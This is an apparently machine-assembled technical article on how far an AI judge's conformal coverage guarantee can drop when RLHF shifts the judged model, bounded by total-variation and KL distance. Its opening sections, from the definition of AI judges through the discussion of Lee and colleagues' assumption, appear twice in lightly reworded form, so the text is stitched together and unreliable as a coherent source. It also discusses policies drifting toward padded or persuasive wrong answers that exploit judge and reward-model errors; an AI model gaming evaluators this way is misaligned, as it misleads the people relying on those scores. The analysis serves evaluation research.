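# How Far an AI Judge's Agreement with Humans Can Fall When the Judged Model Changes: Bounds from Total-Variation and KL Distance

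## A judge checked on one model and used on another

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares another model's outputs in place of a human rater. Developers use these judges because they need more ratings than people can supply. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a million pairs of responses to compare. Judges make mistakes and tend to be overconfident about them, so researchers have begun to attach statistical guarantees to their verdicts. A developer supplies a few hundred human labels and gets back a judge that agrees with people at a stated rate, say 90% of the time. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) still describes work on the uncertainty of AI judges as emerging and limited.

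Suppose a developer collects 500 responses from a chat model, pays people to label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and uses the labels to set a threshold at which the judge meets a 90% target for agreement with humans. (Jung and colleagues used the same numbers in their tests on summaries.) The developer then trains the chat model further, against a reward, and keeps using the same judge and threshold to certify its outputs. But the labels are for the earlier model's responses. The later model writes differently, perhaps in ways that mislead the judge, so the 90% rate is no longer proven. How far the true rate can have fallen depends on how much training has shifted the distribution of responses, which the developer can measure without more human labels.

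### From 500 labels to a threshold

"Agrees with humans at least 90% of the time" needs an exact meaning. In the basic form of the guarantee the judge returns a set of labels for each response, and agreement means that the human's label lies in the set. The probability of this is the coverage. A judge that always returned both labels would have perfect coverage and no use, so a developer wants sets that mostly hold a single label. (Judges that abstain on hard cases, or pass them to a person, need a guarantee of a different form, which comes later.)

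Write x for a prompt, y for a response and h for the label that people give to the two together. The judge reads x and y and assigns each possible label a probability. The score of a label is one minus that probability, so a score near 1 means that the judge had put nearly all its weight on something else. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how to get from scores to a guarantee. Their method, split conformal prediction, has these steps:

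1. For each of the n labelled responses, the calibration set, compute the score of the label that the human gave.
2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate, 0.1 for a 90% target, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new response, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 500 labels and α = 0.1, (1−α)(n+1) is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. Coverage is then at least 1−α, or 90%, and, if no two scores tie, at most 1−α+1/(n+1), or about 90.2%. These bounds hold however bad the judge is, but a bad judge has a high threshold and often returns both labels.

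A smaller example has nine labelled responses and a target of 80%. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the judge returns every label to which it gives a probability of at least 0.40. It returns only "acceptable" for a new response that it rates 75% likely to be acceptable, and both labels for one that it rates 55% likely.

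The 80% comes from ranking the new response's score (the score of the label that a human would give it) together with the other nine. If nothing distinguishes the new response from the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank, counting from the smallest, is eighth or lower, and the chance of that is 8 in 10. The argument assumes nothing about the judge or the shape of the data except exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines to mean that the joint distribution of the data points stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

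The theorem covers the procedure as written, and implementations can differ from it. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied nine variants of conformal prediction to AI judges that rate texts from 1 to 5. The target was to cover the human rating 90% of the time. On four reasoning datasets of around 200 samples each, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, one variant covered it more than 95% of the time and another only 69% to 79% of the time. They split each dataset at random, so exchangeability held, and the theorem holds at any sample size. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the implementation, which is the diagnosis Angelopoulos and Bates recommend whenever the gap is too large for chance.

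Even a correct implementation gives 90% coverage only on average, in two senses. The first average is over calibration sets. The developer has a single set of 500, and the long-run coverage depends on which examples happen to be in it. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, this coverage follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Anything from 87% to 93% is unremarkable, and a drop of a point or so from further training would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

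The other average is over responses, and further training can lower coverage by changing how often each kind of response occurs. Suppose the chat model gives plain answers 90% of the time and padded ones, which are long and confident with invented detail, 10% of the time. The judge's sets contain the human label for every plain answer and miss it for every padded one, so coverage is 90% and the guarantee is met. If training raises the share of padded answers to 30%, coverage drops to 70%, although the judge and the raters treat each answer exactly as before.

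The new response is no longer exchangeable with the others, as the proof requires it to be, and its score is more likely than theirs to land near the top. This kind of drift is also common outside language models. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) ran standard conformal prediction on records of Australian electricity use and saw coverage fall well below the 90% target over a long period. They define the coverage gap as the promised coverage minus the actual coverage.

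### Two measures of how far a model has moved

Researchers in reinforcement learning treat a language model as a policy, which assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. The policy includes sampling settings such as temperature, because they change the distribution. Here π0 is the policy that produced the 500 labelled responses, and π1 is the policy that the judge is later used to certify. In the example, π0 gives padded answers a probability of 0.1 and π1 gives them 0.3.

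The total-variation distance (TV, written τ) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Here the only two outcomes are a padded answer and an unpadded one, and a padded answer has probability 0.3 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other, so τ = 0.2. In general, τ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common.

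The KL divergence, written ε, is the average of ln(π1(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses drawn from π1. For the example it is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Exchanging the two policies changes the result to 0.116. KL divergence also has no upper bound. If π1 gave a 1% chance to a response that π0 could never produce, and the two otherwise nearly matched, the TV distance would be about 0.01 but the KL divergence would be infinite.

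The log-ratio of a language model's whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, the word-pieces that the model writes one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the difference in log-probability at each token as the usual estimate of the penalty at that token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a response of 500 tokens, so a reported KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response. KL figures here are always per response.

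### Training against a reward, with a penalty for moving

Further training of the kind in the example usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early version, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), went as follows. People picked the best of four responses to a prompt, the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, and they then trained a copy of the original language model to earn a high reward. To keep the copy from wandering, they subtracted a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original. The objective has kept that form:

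maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here r is the reward, and both averages run over prompts, with y drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model at the start of this training. The coefficient λ (most papers write β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

The penalty is there because the reward model is also a stand-in for human raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that a policy that stays close to its starting point gives the reward model samples similar to those it was trained on. Likewise, the developer calibrated the judge against human ratings of one policy's outputs, and the judge does worse the further new outputs move from those.

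The exact solution of the objective shows how the KL penalty λ works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training as tilting the reference policy towards responses with high reward. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the total is one. In the padded-answer example, let π0 be the reference and let the reward be 1 for a padded answer and 0 for a plain one. At λ = 0.74, the share of padded answers rises from 10% to 30%, as in the case above. At λ = 0.25, it rises to 86%, the KL divergence reaches 1.58 nats, and the judge's coverage falls to 14%.

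Setting λ does not cap the KL divergence. The same λ can lead to a small or a large divergence, depending on how much reward there is to gain, so the developer has to measure the divergence after training. The penalty also measures distance from π_ref, which may differ from π0, the policy whose responses people labelled. If the 500 labels come from some later checkpoint, a small divergence from π_ref does not by itself imply a small divergence from π0, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Labelling the reference model's responses avoids this problem, because then π0 = π_ref.

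### What stays fixed

Everything that follows rests on one model of the change. Prompts come from the same distribution ρ(x) before and after. Raters label a given prompt and response in the same way, with probability H(h|x, y) for each label h. The judge gives a given prompt and response the same scores. Only the policy differs:

P0(x, y, h) = ρ(x) · π0(y|x) · H(h|x, y)

P1(x, y, h) = ρ(x) · π1(y|x) · H(h|x, y)

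P0 is the distribution of the calibration data, and P1 is the distribution of the data the judge now evaluates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human labelling as a fixed function of the response. Replacing that function with a probability H allows for raters who disagree.

With two of the three factors in common, the distance between the full distributions reduces to a distance between policies. For total variation, take half the sum of |P1 − P0| over all x, y and h:

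½ Σ ρ(x) · |π1(y|x) − π0(y|x)| · H(h|x, y)

For any fixed x and y, the values of H add up to 1 over the labels, so H drops out and leaves the TV distance between π1(·|x) and π0(·|x), averaged over prompts. For KL divergence, ρ and H cancel in the ratio P1/P0 and leave π1(y|x)/π0(y|x), so the average logarithm is the KL divergence between the policies, averaged over prompts. Both results still hold if the judge samples its verdicts at random, since that randomness is another common factor. The developer can measure the shift without raters because the human labels have the same distribution, given the prompt and response, for both models.

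Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The usual remedy is to weight each calibration point by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is often hard to obtain, but for two language models, we can compute it from their log-probabilities, as a later section explains.

Lee and colleagues make a similar but distinct assumption that the judge's error rates stay constant among responses that humans call correct and among those that humans call incorrect, while the share of correct responses may change between calibration and use. They justify this by the common practice of keeping the same judge and judging prompt. Training a model against a reward can violate the assumption even when the judge and prompt stay the same. Suppose that the judge catches plainly wrong answers but accepts persuasive wrong ones. If training makes the persuasive kind a larger share of the wrong answers, the judge's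 error rate on wrong answers rises, although its verdict on each answer is unchanged. Lee and colleagues do note that judgments may depend on features such as length and style, and they discuss a version of their assumption that allows for this. Still, assuming that the judge's behaviour on each response stays fixed is the safer starting point.

There is some evidence that a change of judged model can be harmless. Jung and colleagues split Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between the answers of two anonymous chat models, into two sets with no model in common. They calibrated on one set and tested on the other, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. At every target level they tried, the promised agreement held in more than 90% of runs, and 90% is the success rate their method is designed for. The judge decided slightly fewer cases itself. I would not rely on this result for the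 developer's case.

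## A judge checked on one model and used on another

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares another model's outputs in place of a human rater. Developers use AI judges because they need more ratings than people can supply. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a million pairs of responses that need verdicts. Judges make mistakes and tend to be overconfident, so researchers have begun to attach statistical guarantees to their verdicts. A developer supplies a few hundred human labels and gets a judge that agrees with people at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) still describes work on the uncertainty of AI judges as emerging and limited.

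A developer might collect 500 responses from a chat model, pay people to label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and use the labels to set a judge's threshold so that it meets a 90% target for agreement with humans. (Jung and colleagues also used 500 labels and a 90% target in their tests on summaries.) The developer then trains the chat model further against a reward and keeps using the same judge and threshold to certify its outputs. The 90% rate is no longer proven, because the labels are for the earlier model's responses and the later model writes differently, perhaps in just the ways that cause the judge to make mistakes. How far the true rate can have fallen depends on how far training has shifted the distribution of responses, which the developer can measure without collecting more labels.

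### From 500 labels to a threshold

"Agrees with humans at least 90% of the time" needs an exact meaning. In the basic form of the guarantee the judge returns a set of labels for each response, and agreement means that the human's label lies in the set. The probability of this is the coverage. A judge that always returned both labels would have perfect coverage and no use, so a developer wants sets that mostly hold a single label. (Judges that abstain on hard cases, or pass them to a person, need a guarantee of a different form.)

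Write x for a prompt, y for a response and h for the label that people give to the two together. The judge reads x and y and assigns each possible label a probability. The score of a label is one minus that probability, so a score near 1 means that the judge had put nearly all its weight on something else. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how to get from scores to a guarantee. Their method, split conformal prediction, has these steps:

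1. For each of the n labelled responses, the calibration set, compute the score of the label that the human gave.
2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate, 0.1 for a 90% target, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new response, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 500 labels and α = 0.1, (1−α)(n+1) is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. Coverage is then at least 1−α, or 90%, and if no two scores tie, at most 1−α+1/(n+1), or about 90.2%. This holds however bad the judge is, but a bad judge gets a high threshold and returns both labels much of the time.

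A smaller example has nine labelled responses and a target of 80%. The scores, sorted, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the judge returns every label it gives a probability of at least 0.40. It returns only "acceptable" for a new response that it rates 75% likely to be acceptable, and both labels for one that it rates 55% likely.

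The 80% comes from ranking the new response's score (the score of the label that a human would give it) together with the other nine. If nothing distinguishes the new response from the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has a chance of 8 in 10. This argument holds for any judge and any shape of data, provided the data points are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data points as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

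The theorem covers the procedure as written, but an implementation can differ from it. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied nine variants of conformal prediction to AI judges that rate texts on a scale from 1 to 5. They tested GPT-4o mini as the judge on four reasoning datasets of around 200 samples each, with a target coverage of 90%. One variant covered the human rating more than 95% of the time, and another only 69% to 79% of the time. Exchangeability held because they split each dataset at random, and the theorem holds at any sample size. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the implementation, the diagnosis Angelopoulos and Bates recommend whenever a gap is too large for chance.

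Even a correct implementation gives 90% coverage only on average, and part of that average is over calibration sets. The developer has a single set of 500, and the long-run coverage it yields depends on chance. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, that coverage follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Coverage anywhere from 87% to 93% is therefore unremarkable, and a loss of a point or so from further training would be indistinguishable from this variation.

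The guarantee also averages over responses, so it can fail when further training changes how often the model gives each kind of response. Suppose that the chat model gives plain answers 90% of the time and padded ones, which are long and confident with invented detail, 10% of the time. The judge's sets contain the human label for every plain answer and miss it for every padded one, so coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. If training raises the share of padded answers to 30%, coverage drops to 70%, even though the judge and the raters treat each answer exactly as before.

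In the terms of the proof, the new response is no longer exchangeable with the others, and its score is more likely than theirs to land near the top. Drift of this kind is also common outside language models. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ran standard conformal prediction on records of Australian electricity use and saw coverage fall well below a 90% target over a long stretch of time. They define the coverage gap as the promised coverage minus the coverage obtained.

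### Two measures of how far a model has moved

Researchers in reinforcement learning treat a language model as a policy, which gives a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y for each prompt x. Sampling settings such as temperature are part of the policy because they change this distribution. We write π0 for the policy that produced the 500 labelled responses and π1 for the policy that the judge is later used to certify. In the example, padded answers have probability 0.1 under π0 and 0.3 under π1.

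The total-variation distance (TV, written τ) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For example, if an answer is either padded or not, and a padded answer has probability 0.3 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other, then τ = 0.2. In general, τ is half the sum of the absolute differences in the outcomes' probabilities. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common.

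The KL divergence, written ε, is the average, over responses drawn from π1, of the natural logarithm of π1(y|x)/π0(y|x), measured in nats. For the example it is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154. Exchanging the two policies changes it to 0.116. KL divergence has no upper limit. If π1 gave a 1% chance to some response that π0 could never produce, and otherwise behaved like π0, the TV distance would be 0.01 and the KL divergence would be infinite.

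For a language model, the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens (word-pieces). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the difference in log-probability at each token as a common estimate of the divergence at that token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, so a reported KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. The figures here are per response.

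### Training against a reward, with a penalty for moving

Further training of the kind in the example often takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early version, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), went as follows. People picked the best of four responses to a prompt, the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, and they then trained a copy of the original language model to earn a high reward. To keep the copy from moving too far, they subtracted a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original. The objective has kept that form:

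maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here r is the reward, and both averages are over prompts, with y drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model at the start of this training. The coefficient λ (most papers write β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

The penalty exists because the reward model, like the judge, stands in for human raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that a policy that stays close to its starting point produces samples that are still in-distribution for the reward model. The calibrated judge has the same limitation, because its threshold comes from human labels on one policy's outputs and may not match human opinion on very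 different outputs.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, training tilts the reference policy towards responses with high reward. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the total is one, so a smaller λ tilts the policy further. In the padded-answer example, suppose that π0 is the reference and the reward is 1 for a padded answer and 0 for a plain one. At λ = 0.74 the share of padded answers rises from 10% to 30%, which is the case above. At λ = 0.25 it rises to 86%, the KL divergence reaches 1.58 nats, and the judge's coverage falls to 14%.

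The objective penalizes KL divergence but does not cap it. The same λ can lead to a small or a large divergence, depending on how much reward there is to gain, so the developer has to measure the divergence after training. The penalty also measures distance from π_ref, which may not be π0, the policy whose responses people labelled. If the 500 labels come from a later checkpoint, a small divergence from π_ref does not by itself imply a small divergence from π0, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Labelling the reference model's responses avoids this problem, since then π0 = π_ref.

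### What stays fixed

To turn a distance between policies into a statement about the judge, one has to say what else may change. The simplest model allows nothing else to. Prompts come from the same distribution ρ(x) before and after. Raters label a given prompt and response in the same way, with probability H(h|x, y) for each label h. The judge gives a given prompt and response the same scores. Only the policy differs:

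P0(x, y, h) = ρ(x) · π0(y|x) · H(h|x, y)

P1(x, y, h) = ρ(x) · π1(y|x) · H(h|x, y)

P0 is the distribution of the calibration data, and P1 is the distribution of the data the judge now evaluates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat human labelling as a fixed function of the response in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A probability H can replace that function and also allows for raters who disagree.

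With two of the three factors in common, the distance between the full distributions reduces to a distance between policies. For total variation, take half the sum of |P1 − P0| over all x, y and h:

½ Σ ρ(x) · |π1(y|x) − π0(y|x)| · H(h|x, y)

For any fixed x and y, the values of H add up to 1 over the labels, so H drops out, leaving the TV distance between π1(·|x) and π0(·|x), averaged over prompts. For KL divergence, ρ and H cancel in the ratio P1/P0, which becomes π1(y|x)/π0(y|x). The average logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence between the policies, again averaged over prompts. A judge that samples its verdicts at random doesn't affect either result, because its randomness is another common factor. The developer can therefore measure the shift without raters.

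Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. A standard correction weights each calibration point by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is often hard to obtain, but for two language models it can be computed from their log-probabilities.

Lee and colleagues make a similar-sounding but quite different assumption. They let the share of correct responses change between calibration and use, and assume that the judge's error rates stay constant, both on responses that humans call correct and on those they call incorrect. They justify this by the common practice of keeping the same judge and judging prompt. Training against a reward can break the assumption even when both stay the same. Suppose the judge catches plainly wrong answers but misses persuasive wrong ones. If training makes more of the wrong answers persuasive, the judge's error rate on wrong answers rises, even though its verdict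 on each answer hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues do note that judgments may depend on length and style, and discuss a version of the assumption that allows for this. It is safer to start by assuming that the judge's behaviour on each individual response stays the same.

There is some evidence that changing the judged model can be harmless. Jung and colleagues divided Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between the answers of two anonymous chat models, into two sets with no model in common. They calibrated their method on one set, tested it on the other, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. At every target level they tried, the promised agreement held in more than 90% of runs, the success rate they had designed the method for, and the judge decided slightly fewer cases itself. This only weakly supports the developer's case, because the models in the second set were not produced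 by training those in the first against a reward.

A small distance between π0 and π1 does not bound the fall in agreement if something else has also changed. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) likewise warns that its guarantees hold only under the stated assumptions. The most likely problem is a change in the prompts. If users start to ask for legal advice where they used to ask for recipes, padded answers may become more common even if the policy stays the same, and the developer cannot compute the shift because it has no log-probabilities for users. A milder version of this problem arises when people take the KL divergence from their training logs, which average it over the training prompts rather than the prompts that the judge sees. In long conversations, the policy's responses also affect its later prompts. Treating the whole conversation as a single response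 fixes this, provided that users would still reply to a given history in the same way. The KL divergence then adds up over the turns.

Changed raters are harder to notice. A new contractor or a stricter rule about invented citations alters H, so coverage can fall even if π1 and π0 are identical, and only fresh labels will show it. A changed judge can be corrected without new labels. If the supplier updates the model behind the judge, or someone edits the judging prompt, the old threshold no longer applies, but the developer can run the new judge over the 500 stored responses and reset the threshold from the existing labels, as long as nobody used those labels to build the new judge.

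### Pairs of responses

Many judges compare two responses instead of grading one. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) describes a set-up in which the policy produces two responses to the same prompt and a person says which is better. Each data point then contains two independent draws from the policy, so the log-ratio of the pair is the sum of two log-ratios, and the KL divergence doubles. For the padded answers, it rises from 0.154 to 0.307 nats. The TV distance less than doubles, rising from 0.2 to 0.32.

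This does not happen when only one of the two responses comes from the policy under test. Lee and colleagues pair each response of a target model with one from a randomly chosen opponent. If the opponents come from the same source before and after the judged model changes, their probabilities cancel just as ρ and H do, and the KL divergence stays at 0.154. A developer who wants to know whether the new checkpoint beats the old one can therefore use π0 as the opponent, calibrating the judge on pairs in which both responses come from π0 and then applying it to pairs with one response from π1 and one from π0.

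## Total-variation distance as a limit on lost coverage

If training moves the judged policy from π0 to π1, a total-variation distance of τ, the judge's coverage falls by at most τ, as long as the prompts, raters and judge stay the same. For example, a judge calibrated to 90% coverage on π0 keeps at least 80% on any π1 with τ = 0.1. The proof assumes nothing else about the judge or how π1 differs from π0.

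### The proof

Start with a single calibration set. It determines the threshold q, and once q is a fixed number, "the judge's set contains the human label" is an ordinary event: the collection C of all triples (x, y, h) whose score is at most q. P0(C) is the coverage that this threshold gives on the old policy's responses, and P1(C) is the coverage on the new policy's. Since τ is the largest difference in probability that P0 and P1 give to any event, it limits the difference for this one:

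P1(C) ≥ P0(C) − τ

Now average both sides over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The average of P0(C) is the coverage of split conformal prediction on π0, which is at least 1−α. So

coverage on π1 ≥ 1 − α − τ

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, reach the same result by averaging in the other order. For each possible score, they take the probability, over calibration sets, that the score falls below the threshold. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so its mean can't differ by more than τ between two distributions at distance τ. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns predictors whose use changes the data they are later applied to, proves a similar theorem for each calibration sample separately.

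The inequality also holds for each calibration set, including the developer's own 500 labels, which is slightly stronger than holding only on average. By the Beta distribution of the last section, about 95% of calibration sets with 500 labels give coverage above 87.7% on π0. With τ = 0.1, the same sets give coverage above 77.7% on π1.

Total-variation distance also limits how far coverage can rise. If no two scores tie, coverage on π1 is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1) + τ. For 500 labels and τ = 0.05, coverage lies between 85% and 95.2%. At τ = 0.1 the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains coverage. Coverage above the target doesn't reduce agreement, but the judge returns both labels more often than it needs to.

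The averaging step requires the judge to be independent of the calibration labels. If someone adjusted the judge's prompt until it did well on those 500 responses, the average of P0(C) can drop below 1−α even before any training. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* ensures independence by drawing the calibration sample only after the predictor is fixed.

Nobody should have used the calibration labels to choose π1 either. If the labels did influence training, each possible calibration set leads to its own policy with its own τ, and what survives is a guarantee of 1−α minus the *average* τ. A developer who finds a small τ in the run at hand can't simply subtract it from 90%, because the labels that led to a small move may also be ones that gave a low threshold. (Policies chosen with the calibration data get a section of their own.)

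### When the loss equals τ

The padded answers reach the limit exactly: τ was 0.2, and coverage fell by 20 points. An identity shows why. For a fixed threshold, let c(x, y) be the probability that the human label for a response lies in the judge's set. Some responses become rarer under π1 and others become more common, and the probability that leaves the one group equals the probability that enters the other, namely τ. Therefore

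P0(C) − P1(C) = τ × (average c where π1 gives up probability − average c where π1 adds it)

with each response weighted by how much probability it loses or gains. The loss is τ only if the judge's sets always contain the human label for the responses that π1 gives up and never contain it for those that π1 takes up. Suppose instead that the sets contain the human label for 95% of plain answers and 50% of padded ones. Then the same move costs 0.2 × 0.45, or 9 points. Training that replaces hard cases with easy ones makes the difference negative and raises coverage.

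No bound that uses τ alone can improve on this. For any judge whose scores vary continuously, one can build a bad π1 by moving probability τ from responses that score just below the threshold to responses that score above it. The threshold varies between calibration sets, but with 500 labels it almost always lies between the 85th and 95th percentiles of π0's scores. A policy that moves probability τ from below that range to above it loses τ of coverage for nearly every calibration set. Reinforcement learning can unintentionally move a policy towards this worst case when the reward model and the judge make the same mistakes.

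### Data that drift, and weights for recent labels

The result that most later work cites is more general. Barber and colleagues drop every assumption about how the data points relate to one another. The developer gives each calibration point i a weight a_i between 0 and 1, normally higher for points that resemble the new one. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores, in which point i has the share ã_i = a_i / (a_1 + … + a_n + 1). Write Z for the sequence of the n calibration points followed by the new point, Zⁱ for the same sequence with point i and the new point exchanged, and R(Z) for the list of scores that belongs to Z. Their theorem is

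coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ ã_i · TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two points leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any weights. Otherwise, coverage can fall further the more a swap changes the distribution. The proof uses the same ranking idea as the ordinary guarantee. Points with unusually high scores can hold at most a share α of the total weight. The chance that the new point is among them differs from the chance for point i by at most the total-variation distance between the data before and after swapping the two.

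For independent points, their lemma replaces the distance between sequences with the distance τ_i between the distributions of point i and the new point:

TV(Z, Zⁱ) ≤ 2τ_i − τ_i²

The lemma uses a coupling, which draws two random points jointly so that they coincide as often as possible. If their distributions are at total-variation distance τ, the points coincide with probability 1−τ. Swapping two points changes the sequence in two places. The draws there are independent, so both places agree with probability (1−τ)², and the original and swapped sequences differ with probability at most 1 − (1−τ)² = 2τ − τ².

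In the developer's case, with 500 points from π0, one from π1 and equal weights, the general bound gives a loss of at most 0.19 at τ = 0.1. The direct proof gives at most 0.10, so it guarantees 80% coverage, compared with 71% from the general bound. The general bound is nearly twice as large because it compares the real sequence with one in which the new point has swapped places with a calibration point, and the distributions then differ at two positions. The direct proof compares the real sequence with a hypothetical one whose last point also comes from π0, so only the last position differs.

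Barber and colleagues also note that if the data lie within some distance of an exchangeable sequence, the coverage gap is at most that distance, which for the developer is τ. They consider their own bound much stronger in general, and give an example in which the labels are coin flips whose chance of heads alternates between 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Over a long sequence the alternation is easy to detect, so the distance to every exchangeable sequence is close to 1. But the distributions of any two flips are at most 2δ apart, so their theorem limits the coverage gap to 4δ, or 4 percentage points when δ = 0.01.

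The general theorem is useful to a developer who collects labels throughout training. Suppose raters label 50 responses from each of ten successive checkpoints, and the developer then uses the judge on the eleventh. If each checkpoint is within a TV distance of 0.01 of the one before, then by the triangle inequality the oldest labeled checkpoint is at most 0.1 from the eleventh and the newest at most 0.01. With equal weights, the theorem and the lemma limit the loss of coverage to 10.6 points. Halving the weight with each step back in time lowers the limit to 3.9 points. It also reduces the effective sample size, the number of unweighted labels that would be as informative as the weighted set, from 500 to about 150.

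Two simpler schemes do well on the same numbers. The developer could keep only the newest 50 labels, for which the direct proof limits the loss to 1 point, though coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Or the developer could pick a checkpoint at random for each of the 500 responses, which makes the labels independent draws from a single mixture of policies. That mixture is within a total-variation distance of 0.055 of the judged policy, so the direct proof limits the loss to 5.5 points.

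The weights can also limit the coverage lost after an abrupt change. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 with each step back, and the policy last changed 300 labels ago, the loss is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percentage points, however large the change was. The theorem requires the developer to choose the weights without looking at the data, so it does not cover likelihood ratios, which depend on each response.

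### How much coverage drifting data cost

Barber and colleagues compared three procedures, each with a 90% coverage target, on simulated data and two real datasets. The standard procedure weights all past points equally. The second multiplies a point's weight by 0.99 for each step back in time, and the third also fits the underlying prediction model with decaying weights. The simulated data are 2,000 points from a linear model with four inputs, whose coefficients jump at points 500 and 1,500 in one version and drift steadily in another. The electricity data are the Australian records from the last section. For the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 others, with weights based on how similar the counties were in 2016.

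| Data | Standard | Weighted | Weighted, with weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, order shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Election | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The shuffled electricity data serve as a control because shuffling restores exchangeability, and the standard procedure's coverage returns to 90%. The election data are the closest to the developer's problem, since the calibration and test data come from visibly different sources. On the election data, the weights recovered only about half of the lost coverage.

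These losses are much smaller than the theorem allows. The coefficients imply a TV distance of about 0.69 between the simulated data just before and just after the first jump. At that distance the lemma allows a loss of up to 90 points, so it guarantees only that coverage right after the jump is at least zero. The standard procedure lost coverage steeply after each jump but averaged 83.5% over the run. Barber and colleagues call the result meaningless when the bound is very large, and recommend the method when there is some reason to expect small distances.

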